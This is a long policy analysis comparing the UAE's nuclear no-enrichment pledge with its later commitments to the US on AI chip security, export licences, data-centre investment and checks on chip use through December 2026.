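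At 6.9 SWU per kilogram, Barakah needs between 560,000 and 740,000 SWU a year. That is at most a tenth of what Orano's Georges Besse II plant in France can supply, which is about 7.5 million SWU a year. It would take some 16 to 21 reactors like Barakah's to use the full output of even a plant that supplies 3 million SWU a year.

Enrichment is also cheap to buy. American reactor operators bought 13 million units of enrichment (SWU) in 2025 at an average of $108.70 each, according to the US Energy Information Administration. At that price, enrichment for Barakah would cost about $60 million to $80 million a year, or at most 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. That estimate is consistent with ENEC's own contracts, under which it expected to pay $3 billion over 15 years, or $200 million a year, for uranium, conversion and enrichment together.

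That bill is also the most the UAE could save by enriching its own uranium. A $1 billion plant that cost nothing to run would still take more than 12 years to pay for itself. In practice, the UAE would also have to pay staff and either develop centrifuges or find a country willing to sell them. Even if the price of enrichment doubled, the case for building a plant would be poor. South Korea operates far more reactors than the UAE and still buys its enrichment abroad. It recently agreed to take a decade of supplies from a planned American plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus awarded Korean contract for enriched uranium*.

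The military value of such a plant would be much greater. By the same formula, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 208 SWU. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and producing that amount takes fewer than 6,000 SWU. A plant big enough to fuel Barakah could, with its centrifuges rearranged, produce enough for about a hundred bombs a year. Under the ban, the UAE therefore gives up almost nothing as a producer of electricity, but it does give up a route to the bomb that some governments would sacrifice a great deal to keep.

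### Why the UAE kept the pledge

Forgoing enrichment had little commercial cost, so ENEC never had a business reason to press for it. That does not explain why the UAE's rulers gave up the military option and kept to that decision while Iran expanded its enrichment programme.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is a large part of why the UAE has kept its pledge. Korean and European companies help to run the Barakah plant as well as to fuel it. In 2017 Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a KEPCO subsidiary, agreed to provide 400 qualified staff until 2030, and in 2018 the French company EDF signed a ten-year support agreement. If the UAE started enriching uranium, the United States could demand its parts back and would press South Korea to stop helping. This threat is more serious than it was in 2012, when the plant was a construction site, because the plant now supplies a quarter of the country's electricity.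 Other suppliers would have no duty to stop, however, and Tenex, a Russian state company, might well keep supplying the UAE.

The UAE also relies on the United States for its defence. The Obama administration notified Congress of $8.8 billion in possible arms sales to the UAE in 2009 and 2010, in addition to those the Bush administration had proposed, according to the Congressional Research Service. A secret enrichment programme would have risked that relationship for an option the UAE might never use. The 2026 war has made American protection more valuable but has also shown that the alliance can attract attacks. If Emirati leaders came to doubt that Washington would defend them, they would lose one of their main reasons for restraint and have cause to reconsider it.

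The UAE also worked on its reputation. When ENEC announced the 2012 fuel contracts, its chief executive, Mohamed Al Hammadi, called them an example of how the UAE "continues to set the gold standard". A good reputation reassured lenders, suppliers and neighbours during construction, and it won the UAE support in American industry. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Supporting Peaceful Nuclear Energy Cooperation* describes how the council lobbied Congress for the 123 agreement and names Bechtel and Westinghouse among the companies that later worked on the Emirati programme.

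The UAE's leaders may also have believed in the policy itself. Ganapathy argues that they wanted to show Iran and the whole region that a country can have nuclear power without moving towards weapons. The history offers some support for this, since the UAE announced the pledge before the United States had made it a legal condition and then wrote it into UAE law. But the ambassador's reported complaint in 2015 suggests that at least one senior official saw the ban as part of a bargain that others also had to honour.

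It is hard to tell whether the UAE kept the pledge out of conviction, because all its other motives also favoured keeping it. Enrichment would have saved little money, and starting it would have put the reactors, the alliance and the country's reputation at risk. A government that did not care about non-proliferation would probably have made the same choice. The UAE's sincerity would be easier to judge if keeping the pledge put it at a disadvantage, for example if Saudi Arabia began enriching with American approval and the UAE still did not.

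## What the UAE has promised about AI chips and data centres

The UAE made its nuclear pledge in a single published agreement, but its promises about AI chips are spread over three years of company statements, contracts, summaries and declarations. The texts that would matter most in a dispute are not public. Some of the promises come from the government and others from G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser.

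The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that Washington began restricting shipments of advanced AI chips to the Gulf in 2023 because it feared that the technology would reach China. A promise not to re-export the chips would only partly address that fear. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* explains that customers can use AI chips over the internet, so a Chinese company could use a chip that never leaves Abu Dhabi. Promises to prevent diversion therefore need to cover who uses the chips as well as where they are.

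The table lists the main promises in order.

| Date | Promise and document | Who promised whom | What is public | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Remove Chinese hardware and sell Chinese investments; no known single document | G42, to Microsoft and US officials | Interviews and press statements | Company undertaking |
| April 2024 | Security and export-control standards; Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement | G42 and Microsoft, with assurances to both governments | An outline | Company undertaking |
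| 23 September 2024 | Cooperate on AI; joint statement | The two governments, to each other | The statement | Political declaration |
| 15 May 2025 | Align security rules, prevent diversion, fund US data centres; AI Acceleration Partnership | UAE government, to the US government | Summaries | State commitment |
| 19 November 2025 | Meet security and reporting requirements; export authorisation | G42, to the US Commerce Department | The number of chips, but not the requirements | Licence condition |
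| 14 January 2026 | Cooperate on secure supply chains; Pax Silica | UAE government, to the other signatories | The declaration | Political declaration |
| February 2026 | Build a system that shows US officials how G42's chips are used | G42, to US officials | A statement of intent | Company undertaking |
| 26 March 2026 | Stand by the investment pledge; working-group meeting | UAE government, to the US government | A summary | State commitment, restated |
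| 10 July 2026 | Match investment in US AI infrastructure; reported in a US release | UAE government, to the US government | The US account of it | State commitment, restated |
| November 2026 | Combat unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology; San Francisco Declaration | UAE government, to nine other governments | Its aim and signatories | Political declaration |

### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

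G42 made its first promises before the UAE government made any. CSIS reports that in November 2023 the company sold its stakes in the Chinese technology firms ByteDance (which owns TikTok), Honor (a phone maker) and xFusion (a server maker). A month later, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company could not work with both American and Chinese partners. By February 2024, G42's investment arm said it had sold all its investments in China.

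G42 also promised to remove Chinese equipment from its data centres, including equipment from Huawei, China's largest telecoms supplier. A company representative valued this hardware at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although another admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. According to The Star, Microsoft's partnership with G42 depended largely on G42's promise to unwind its ties with Huawei.

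Installing new Huawei servers would clearly break G42's promise. Other cases are less clear, because G42 does not appear to have published the promise. For example, Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had passed to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. That transfer would satisfy a promise only to sell G42's own holdings, but not a promise that Abu Dhabi's AI investors would leave China.

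The undertaking also covers only one company. The state telecoms group e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei in February 2024, when it owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds data centres for Microsoft. It sold that stake in early 2025. UAE officials told the CSIS researchers that they accepted "decoupling" from China in AI, but one of them called a complete break with China "anathema". These were private remarks, and the government does not appear to have publicly promised to end Chinese involvement in its AI industry. It is reasonable for Washington to want this, and critics in Congress sometimes hold the UAE to that standard anyway. In one letter, the office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, objected that the Commerce Department had upgraded the UAE's export status without evidence that it had "fully cut off" AI and technology cooperation with China.

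### The Microsoft agreement and G42's own controls

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. The deal came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is between the two companies. They drew it up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the agreement's standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI as binding. The companies do not appear to have published the text. CSIS cites reports that the deal bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and that G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or armed forces.

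If G42 broke those terms, Microsoft would have the most direct remedy, since it could withhold services or enforce the contract. The US government might have no right to enforce it. But it could, without proving a breach, refuse G42 further chips or put it on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified US goods.

G42 has also adopted its own safeguards as part of its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system that controls who can access its US-origin chips and for what purpose. Company documents that the CSIS researchers saw list more than 100 measures from NIST SP 800-53, a US government security standard, and extra checks on customers, especially those training the most advanced AI models. The researchers noted that many of these measures are normal in commercial data centres and that they could not judge how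 well G42 had implemented them.

In February 2026 G42 announced "its intent to develop and implement" a stronger assurance framework for US chips (The National, 2026). Its central part is a "common operating picture", a system meant to let American officials see who is using the chips. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed the plan but described it as voluntary. G42 could therefore abandon it without breaking any known legal duty, but doing so would disappoint the officials who decide on the company's access to chips.

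### What the government promised in May 2025

The UAE government made its most important AI promises on 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. It is hard to tell how binding they are, because neither government appears to have released the full text of the framework that contains them. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, a four-paragraph summary that the UAE's foreign ministry also published, refers to "joint commitments" without listing them. American officials have since described the framework as a signed document. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, signed an agreement on 15 May to build a data-centre campus, according to a photo caption in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*.

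The clearest public wording comes from the American side. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) attributes three promises to the UAE:

- to "further align" its national security regulations with those of the United States
- to provide strong protections against the diversion of US-origin technology
- to invest in, build or finance US data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE"

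The promise to align regulations is the hardest to test. The public wording sets no deadline and does not name the UAE laws that need to change, so almost any new export-control or investment-screening rule would count as progress. The UAE would clearly break the promise only by moving away from American rules, for instance by repealing controls it already has.

The promise on diversion is more concrete. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) commits the UAE to "stringent measures" against diversion and both governments to stronger checks on customers' identities. It reserves the computing power of the planned 5-gigawatt campus for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. A smuggled shipment would break this promise if the UAE had failed to take the measures it agreed to. Allowing an unapproved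 Chinese customer to use the campus would most likely break it too. A single theft that the authorities promptly investigated probably would not, because the UAE promised to take measures and could hardly guarantee that no chip would go missing.

The release is less consistent about who will run the campus. It states that G42 will build the campus and that several US companies will help to operate it, but it also quotes Lutnick as saying that "American companies will operate the data centers". The difference matters for security because an American operator is directly subject to US courts.

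### Matching the UAE's data centres in America

There are several versions of the UAE's data-centre promise. The White House described it in terms of the facilities' size and power. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* describes a dollar-for-dollar rule, under which each dollar the UAE spends on data centres in its region must be matched by one for AI infrastructure in the United States. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, used the looser phrase "dual investments". If construction costs differ between the two countries, the UAE could meet one version but not another.

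The words "invest in, build, or finance" are even more open to interpretation. If an Emirati fund bought a tenth of a 5-gigawatt American site, the UAE could count the whole site, while a sceptic would count half a gigawatt. It is also unclear whether earlier investments count. In January 2025, for example, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 helped to found, was already one of the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion American data-centre project.

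In March 2025 the UAE made a larger and vaguer pledge, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years in fields that include energy, biotechnology and manufacturing as well as AI. The US government has given very different figures for what the UAE had already invested. The White House put Emirati direct investment in the country at $35 billion in 2023, whereas a Commerce Department rule in July 2026 gave a figure of over $1 trillion, which may include promised money or other kinds of holdings. Without an agreed way of counting, the United States would find it hard to prove that the UAE had broken either investment promise.

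The United States might not need to prove that the UAE has invested too little, because it can respond by making chips harder to get. Nothing public gives it a right to compensation for a shortfall. American officials have continued to discuss investment and chip exports together. At the first interagency meeting of the partnership's working group, on 26 March 2026, the UAE repeated its $1.4 trillion investment pledge and the two sides discussed export controls, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. The meeting came more than ten months after the May 2025 deal, although the governments had agreed to set up the group within 30 days of it.

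### From licence conditions to licence-free chips

Export licences turned some of these general promises into duties for a particular buyer. According to company documents that CSIS saw, licences that the US government granted in 2024 required record-keeping, inspections and computer-security monitoring, and G42 had to report any failure to comply.

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, among the most powerful chips then sold by the American company Nvidia. The word "equivalent" suggests that G42 could choose other models if their total computing power stayed within the limit. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, estimated that one gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 such chips. On that estimate, the authorised chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 7 per cent of the campus's planned first gigawatt.

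The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department did not list them, and it was still discussing them with the company when it announced the approval. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute was urging the department to publish them. G42 said in its own announcement, which appeared as AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, that its Regulated Technology Environment would govern how it deployed the chips. If Commerce wrote this voluntary company programme into the licence, it became a legal requirement.

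Breaching a licence condition has much clearer consequences than breaching the May 2025 framework. The Commerce Department can revoke the licence, impose fines and bar the offender from receiving US goods. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for wilful violations, but they would have difficulty bringing an executive in Abu Dhabi to trial, so losing future chips is probably a more serious threat to G42 than prosecution.

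Eight months later, Washington removed the licence requirement for the most important buyers. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July 2026. It lets three groups in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without a licence: UAE government agencies, including the armed forces; G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42; and eight American companies and their subsidiaries, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. All other recipients in the UAE still need a licence, including Emirati state-owned companies that are not on the list. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, notes that some press accounts wrongly described the chips as licence-free for the whole country.

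The change may have released G42 from the reporting duties it accepted eight months earlier, in November. Under US export regulations, a buyer is normally free of a licence's conditions once the same goods no longer need a licence, unless Commerce preserved those conditions in some other agreement. The general bans on certain users and uses still apply, and so does the rule that the final recipient and every end user must be on the approved list. G42 would therefore break US law if it passed its chips to an unlisted company without a licence.

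Washington also kept a simple way to put pressure on G42. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. The two companies must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, and the rule does not define that phrase. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. American owners would give US authorities someone in the United States to hold responsible. If there is no sale, officials can judge a new application on G42's record without having to show that it broke a particular promise.

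How strictly they would judge it depends partly on politics. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, questioned the July decision. She cited reports that Emirati entities tied to the country's top intelligence official had invested $500 million in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture.

### Declarations with no penalties

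The remaining promises are political. On 23 September 2024, under President Biden, the US and UAE governments issued a statement on AI cooperation. It set out shared aims but gave neither side a specific duty to supply or guard chips, although CSIS calls it a bilateral cooperation agreement. Christakos, Butcher and colleagues summarise the statement for business readers in *United States and United Arab Emirates promote cooperation on artificial intelligence*. On 2 November 2025, the two governments signed a further memorandum on energy and AI, which The National (2025) described as a preliminary agreement to speed up their collaboration.

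On 14 January 2026, the UAE signed Pax Silica, a US-led declaration that aligned it with countries such as Japan, South Korea and Britain on secure supply chains for AI and semiconductors. Its newest promise is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, signed by the United States and nine other countries, including the UAE and Qatar.

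A government can act against the spirit of such a declaration without giving anyone a legal claim. If the UAE tolerated a smuggling network, the US could criticize its government, exclude it from later meetings or ask the other signatories to pressure it. Any serious penalty would have to come from US export controls. The declarations could still influence how officials use those controls, because the July rule requires them to weigh national security and foreign policy interests when a company in the UAE asks for approval.

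### What Washington promised in return

According to its official summary, the May 2025 framework commits the United States to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of the campus's first gigawatt of capacity. It also commits both governments to making it easier for Emirati funds to invest in America. The summary gives no number of chips or delivery date.

The figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from unnamed sources, who told Reuters before the visit that the UAE could be allowed to import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips from 2025. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, noted that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had mentioned wider access to chips in its statements. Middle East AI News reported that the quota would run until 2027 and perhaps 2030, that American companies would manage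 80 per cent of the computing power, and that G42 could acquire the other 100,000 chips a year.

The reported number is plausible as a plan. Combs, in *UAE chip deal*, quotes Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, who calculated that a 5-gigawatt campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five years of imports at the reported rate. But the US has not promised that rate in any published document, so the UAE could not point to an official text if fewer chips arrived. The only official ceiling for G42, set in November 2025, was 35,000 chips, about a third of its reported share for a single year. The July 2026 rule sets no ceiling for the recipients it names.

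American officials offered a stronger assurance at the March 2026 meeting. They called the US commitments, including the UAE's continued access to US-origin chips, "ironclad", but made that access depend on "demonstrable security compliance", which the United States judges. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) linked the licence-free approvals to the framework and reported that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment. The Commerce Department also promised to decide within 30 days whether to approve other companies that apply, and to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

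These US commitments help the UAE plan its purchases, but the United States can withdraw them by issuing another rule. No public evidence suggests that the UAE could demand anything in return for money it had already invested.

### Terms compared with Saudi Arabia's

No published text promises that the UAE will get chips on terms equal to Saudi Arabia's. The nuclear agreement has an equal-terms clause, but it covers only peaceful nuclear cooperation, and the official summaries of the May 2025 framework contain nothing similar. The framework itself is unpublished and could contain such a promise, but neither government has publicly mentioned one.

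In November 2025 the Commerce Department did set the same ceiling for the two countries. In a single announcement, it authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on conditions it described in the same words. The department chose to treat them equally, and its decision gave neither country a right to the same treatment later.

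The July rule then moved the UAE from export-control category D:4 to A:5, the group that gets the most favourable treatment, but did not change Saudi Arabia's status. The UAE had long been in D:4 with Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen, and one Emirati official had complained to the CSIS researchers about being "grouped with our crazy neighbors". The UAE still has less access to AI chips than the other A:5 members. The Commerce Department generally does not enforce the chip licence requirement for them, but it still enforces it for any buyer in the UAE that is not on its approved list.

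## How the AI promises are checked and how far they have been kept

No international agency inspects AI chips the way the IAEA inspects nuclear fuel. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, does most of the checking, and it relies heavily on records that G42 and other chip buyers keep. In July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licences for the most important buyers, which gave up one of its best opportunities to demand those records.

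### From licence application to data centre

If a buyer in the UAE needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS and names the recipient, the end users and the intended use. The State, War and Energy departments can review the application and propose conditions. Before it decides, BIS may also send an official to the buyer's premises to check that the business is real and suited to the order.

G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies now skip this review for AI chips, and other companies can ask to join them. Under the July rule in the Federal Register, the Commerce Secretary decides on these requests after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the War and Energy departments no role in the decision, so fewer agencies could examine a company's request for standing permission to import chips than would review a license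 for a single shipment.

BIS has previously approved foreign buyers in advance through its "validated end-user" programme. In 2024 it opened the programme to data centres, to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The July rule's entries for G42 and Core42 do not specify a security standard.

Once the chips are running, the data-centre operator has to check who owns each customer that rents them, including through holding companies, and what the customer wants the computing power for. G42 does this through its Regulated Technology Environment. Middle East AI News reported that, at the working-group meeting in March 2026, American officials acknowledged G42's progress and both governments called the system a gold-standard framework. The same article describes the system as both operational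 and still in development, so G42 had probably not finished it.

A US rule on selling chips to China gives an idea of how much regulators can demand. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires exporters to show that the buyer will screen remote users, and to list any from China and several other countries. An independent laboratory must also confirm what the chips can do. BIS may have put similar conditions in G42's 2025 authorisation, but it has not published them.

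American companies that operate part of the Abu Dhabi campus will know which accounts use their machines and can shut an account down. This is a safeguard, but like G42, these companies also earn money from their customers, so they have some reason not to investigate a large one closely. The July rule does not require these companies to report their UAE customers to BIS.

BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive American goods. Export control officers can visit a recipient after delivery and compare what they find with the shipping records. G42's 2024 licences also required inspections, but Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the company can now buy chips without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments.

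The public sees very little of how the AI promises are checked. US law generally keeps export-licence information confidential, and no organisation is responsible for publishing a yearly conclusion about the UAE's chips, as the IAEA is for its nuclear material. Outside researchers can follow construction of the campus on satellite images, but they cannot see what the computers inside are doing.

### What a chip count can show

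David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in May 2025 that smuggling from large data centres was easy to prevent because server racks weigh about two tons and an inspector can count them. He was largely right about theft and resale. Nvidia puts 72 of its most advanced processors in a rack, so G42's November 2025 allowance would fill fewer than 1,000 racks. A small team could count them in a day or two and check serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records, so any racks sent to China would be obviously missing.

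A count is much less useful for showing who is using the chips. Someone has to have uranium to misuse it, but a company in Shanghai could rent chips in Abu Dhabi and an inspector would find all the chips still there. A count also would not reveal whether someone had copied the finished model, which is a set of files, and sent it abroad.

G42's proposed "common operating picture" is supposed to fill this gap. The UAE Embassy describes a pilot system that uses cryptography to track every workload and every token (a small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes) in real time.

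There is little evidence so far that the system works. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who welcomed the plan, said it "could allow" total transparency, and in March G42 and its American partners were still exploring it. The embassy has since called it a pilot. Even a finished system would work only if G42 ran it on every rack and each customer was who it claimed to be, and cryptography can guarantee neither. A shell company in a third country with a hidden Chinese owner would look like an authorised user, so checking who owns each customer may matter more than tracking tokens.

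### The November 2026 rule on remote use

Until November 2026, US law treated buying chips and renting them differently. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence to receive advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), and Mondaq (2026), a legal-news site, lists the UAE among the places where it applies. But BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. US export controls therefore generally did not stop a data centre in Dubai from renting a Chinese company a server that the company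 would have needed a licence to import.

Washington had covered some of this gap in the UAE by writing limits on remote access into individual export licences. Just Security warned in July that those limits ended with the licences. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, instead argued that the July decision would strengthen AI security, and called some of the commentary about it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

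On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule that closes much of the gap. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions.

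The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, if the supplier knows that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covers a data centre that takes on such customers later. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

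1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The chips G42 got permission to buy in 2025 are more than twice as powerful as the H100, so fewer than 350 of them, under 1 per cent of its allowance, would reach the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips, each with about the same TPP as the H100. Their combined TPP was nearly three times the limit. The rule would therefore cover a large training run but not smaller ones below the threshold.

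The data-centre requirement applies in the UAE as it does everywhere else, although the UAE is not among the five countries that the rule singles out for a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). G42 must comply despite its licence-free status, because the July rule left a set of restrictions on end uses in force and BIS has added the new requirement to that set. American companies with data centres in the UAE must comply too. Their exemption is for shipments to the five listed countries, and it comes with monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

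Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. That deadline falls seven weeks before the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire, so officials should know something about how the two companies responded when deciding whether to renew the approvals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also warns that Washington may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE gained its better status only in July and would lose a good deal if it were downgraded.

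The rule still leaves some gaps. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. A Chinese customer might stay under it by renting from unconnected operators. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, and an operator might struggle to tell whether a customer was using rented chips for anything else.

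### The record to December 2026

| Promise | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| G42 removes Chinese equipment and sells Chinese investments | Disputed | An outside audit of the equipment and of who owns the investments now |
| The UAE prevents diversion of US technology | Disputed | Published inspection results and records of remote users |
| G42 lets US officials see how its chips are used | Pending | An independent test of the finished system |
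| The United States gives the UAE access to advanced chips | Kept, after long delays | Delivery figures, to show how much access it has given |
| The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus opens | Pending | Confirmation of how much computing power is running |
| The UAE matches its data centres with investment in America | Impossible to judge | An agreed way of counting and a list of projects |
| The UAE aligns its security rules with American ones | Impossible to judge | A list of the laws that have to change |

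### Huawei and the smuggling reports

G42 has said that it sold its Chinese investments, and Washington's approval of chips for the company gives some indirect support to its claim of a break with China. Officials would have had trouble defending those approvals if they believed that Huawei equipment was still running beside American servers. But Just Security suggests that G42's reported ties to Huawei may explain the State Department's caution about sending it technology. G42's Chinese holdings also went to another Abu Dhabi company under Sheikh Tahnoon, so it is debatable how complete the break was.

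Members of Congress had raised G42's links to China before the company's deal with Microsoft. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. G42 denied having ties to the Chinese government or military.

A more serious allegation is that G42 supplied technology to Huawei. The *Financial Times* reported that US intelligence from 2022 indicated such a transfer, and that China's military had used the technology to improve its missiles. G42 rejected the allegation. If the intelligence was right, the transfer came before G42's promises and so did not break them. It would still be a strong reason for outside checks on G42, which now receives American chips without individual licences.

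The smuggling reports are more about the UAE as a trading centre than about G42. In January 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed source as saying that organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China through countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. One anonymous source does not show how many chips passed through the UAE, or whether Emirati officials knew. The Commerce Department took a more favourable view in its July rule, calling the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade. The UAE's absence from November's list of high-risk countries fits that view, although Washington also had diplomatic reasons not to add a country it had just upgraded.

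Heavy racks in a data centre are difficult to smuggle out, and they are much easier to monitor than a few dozen servers that a trading company imports and re-exports. The smuggling risk is greatest among unlisted buyers in the UAE, and the July rule kept the licence requirement for them.

### Late chips and the Abu Dhabi campus

The United States was slow to deliver its side of the May 2025 framework. According to Just Security, G42 waited six months for permission to buy up to 35,000 chips, after seeking 100,000 a year in earlier discussions. The Commerce Department reportedly gave permission only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. In May 2026, Ambassador Al Otaiba confirmed that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the UAE but did not say how many. Just Security reported that G42 had received no more than a first batch before the July rule.

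Some American companies had a shorter wait. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to the UAE.

Because of these delays, the UAE has been guarding large numbers of the newest chips for only months. The lack of a known major breach at G42 in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of good security.

The campus also depends on the chips. The embassy expects the campus's first 500 megawatts to come online in 2026. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of the authorised chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, so 500 megawatts would need about 175,000. G42's 2025 allowance would cover only a fifth of that, and the rest would have to come from American companies or from purchases since July. The buildings could have power before they have many chips, and both governments could still describe the first phase as open.

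War has made the schedule harder to meet. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centres in the UAE and Bahrain early in the conflict, and Amazon's servers in both countries were still offline in July. Satellite images suggested that work on the campus was continuing, but Just Security wrote that the war had almost certainly slowed it. A late opening of the first phase would be weak evidence of bad faith, because the UAE has strong commercial reasons to finish it.

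### Investment in America

The UAE promised to match the data centres it builds at home with data centres in America, so its obligation depends on how much it has built at home. American licensing delays held back that construction. Washington had meanwhile made chip exports conditional on progress with the investment, so each government could blame the other for a slow start.

Emirati money has gone into American data centres. In October 2025, for example, a group of investors including MGX agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion. Buying a company counts as investing in data centres under the White House's wording, but it does not by itself add any computing power. MGX's share of the price is also much less than $40 billion.

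When the UAE renewed this promise in July, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave no figure for what the country had spent. The UAE may well have spent more than it owes so far, because little of its own campus was running by then, but outsiders cannot confirm this without project figures.

### Export-control law

The UAE replaced its 2007 export-control law in 2021. The new law shows progress since the congressional hearings of 2009, but it cannot count as fulfilling the promise to "further align" UAE security rules with American ones, which the UAE made only in 2025.

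In March 2026 the two governments were still discussing how to implement export controls and investment screening. When the Commerce Department upgraded the UAE in July, it praised the country's commitment to effective controls but named no new Emirati law. Just Security concluded that the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments in return for the upgrade. The department may have been rewarding work already done, but its published explanation gives few details of that work.

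### Doubts about American enforcement

Much of the public case for trusting the UAE with chips rests on US government decisions, so it matters whether those decisions were impartial. Critics point to Emirati investments in businesses tied to President Trump's family. Just Security notes that the first chip approvals for G42 under Trump came after G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, bought a $500 million stake in World Liberty Financial.

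MGX provided a second benefit by using USD1, a digital currency that World Liberty issues and keeps at a value of one dollar. MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The issuer of such a currency holds reserves to back it and can keep the interest. At 4 per cent, $2 billion in reserves would earn about $80 million a year. After the July rule promised MGX favourable treatment, Senator Warren called for Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify about the rule.

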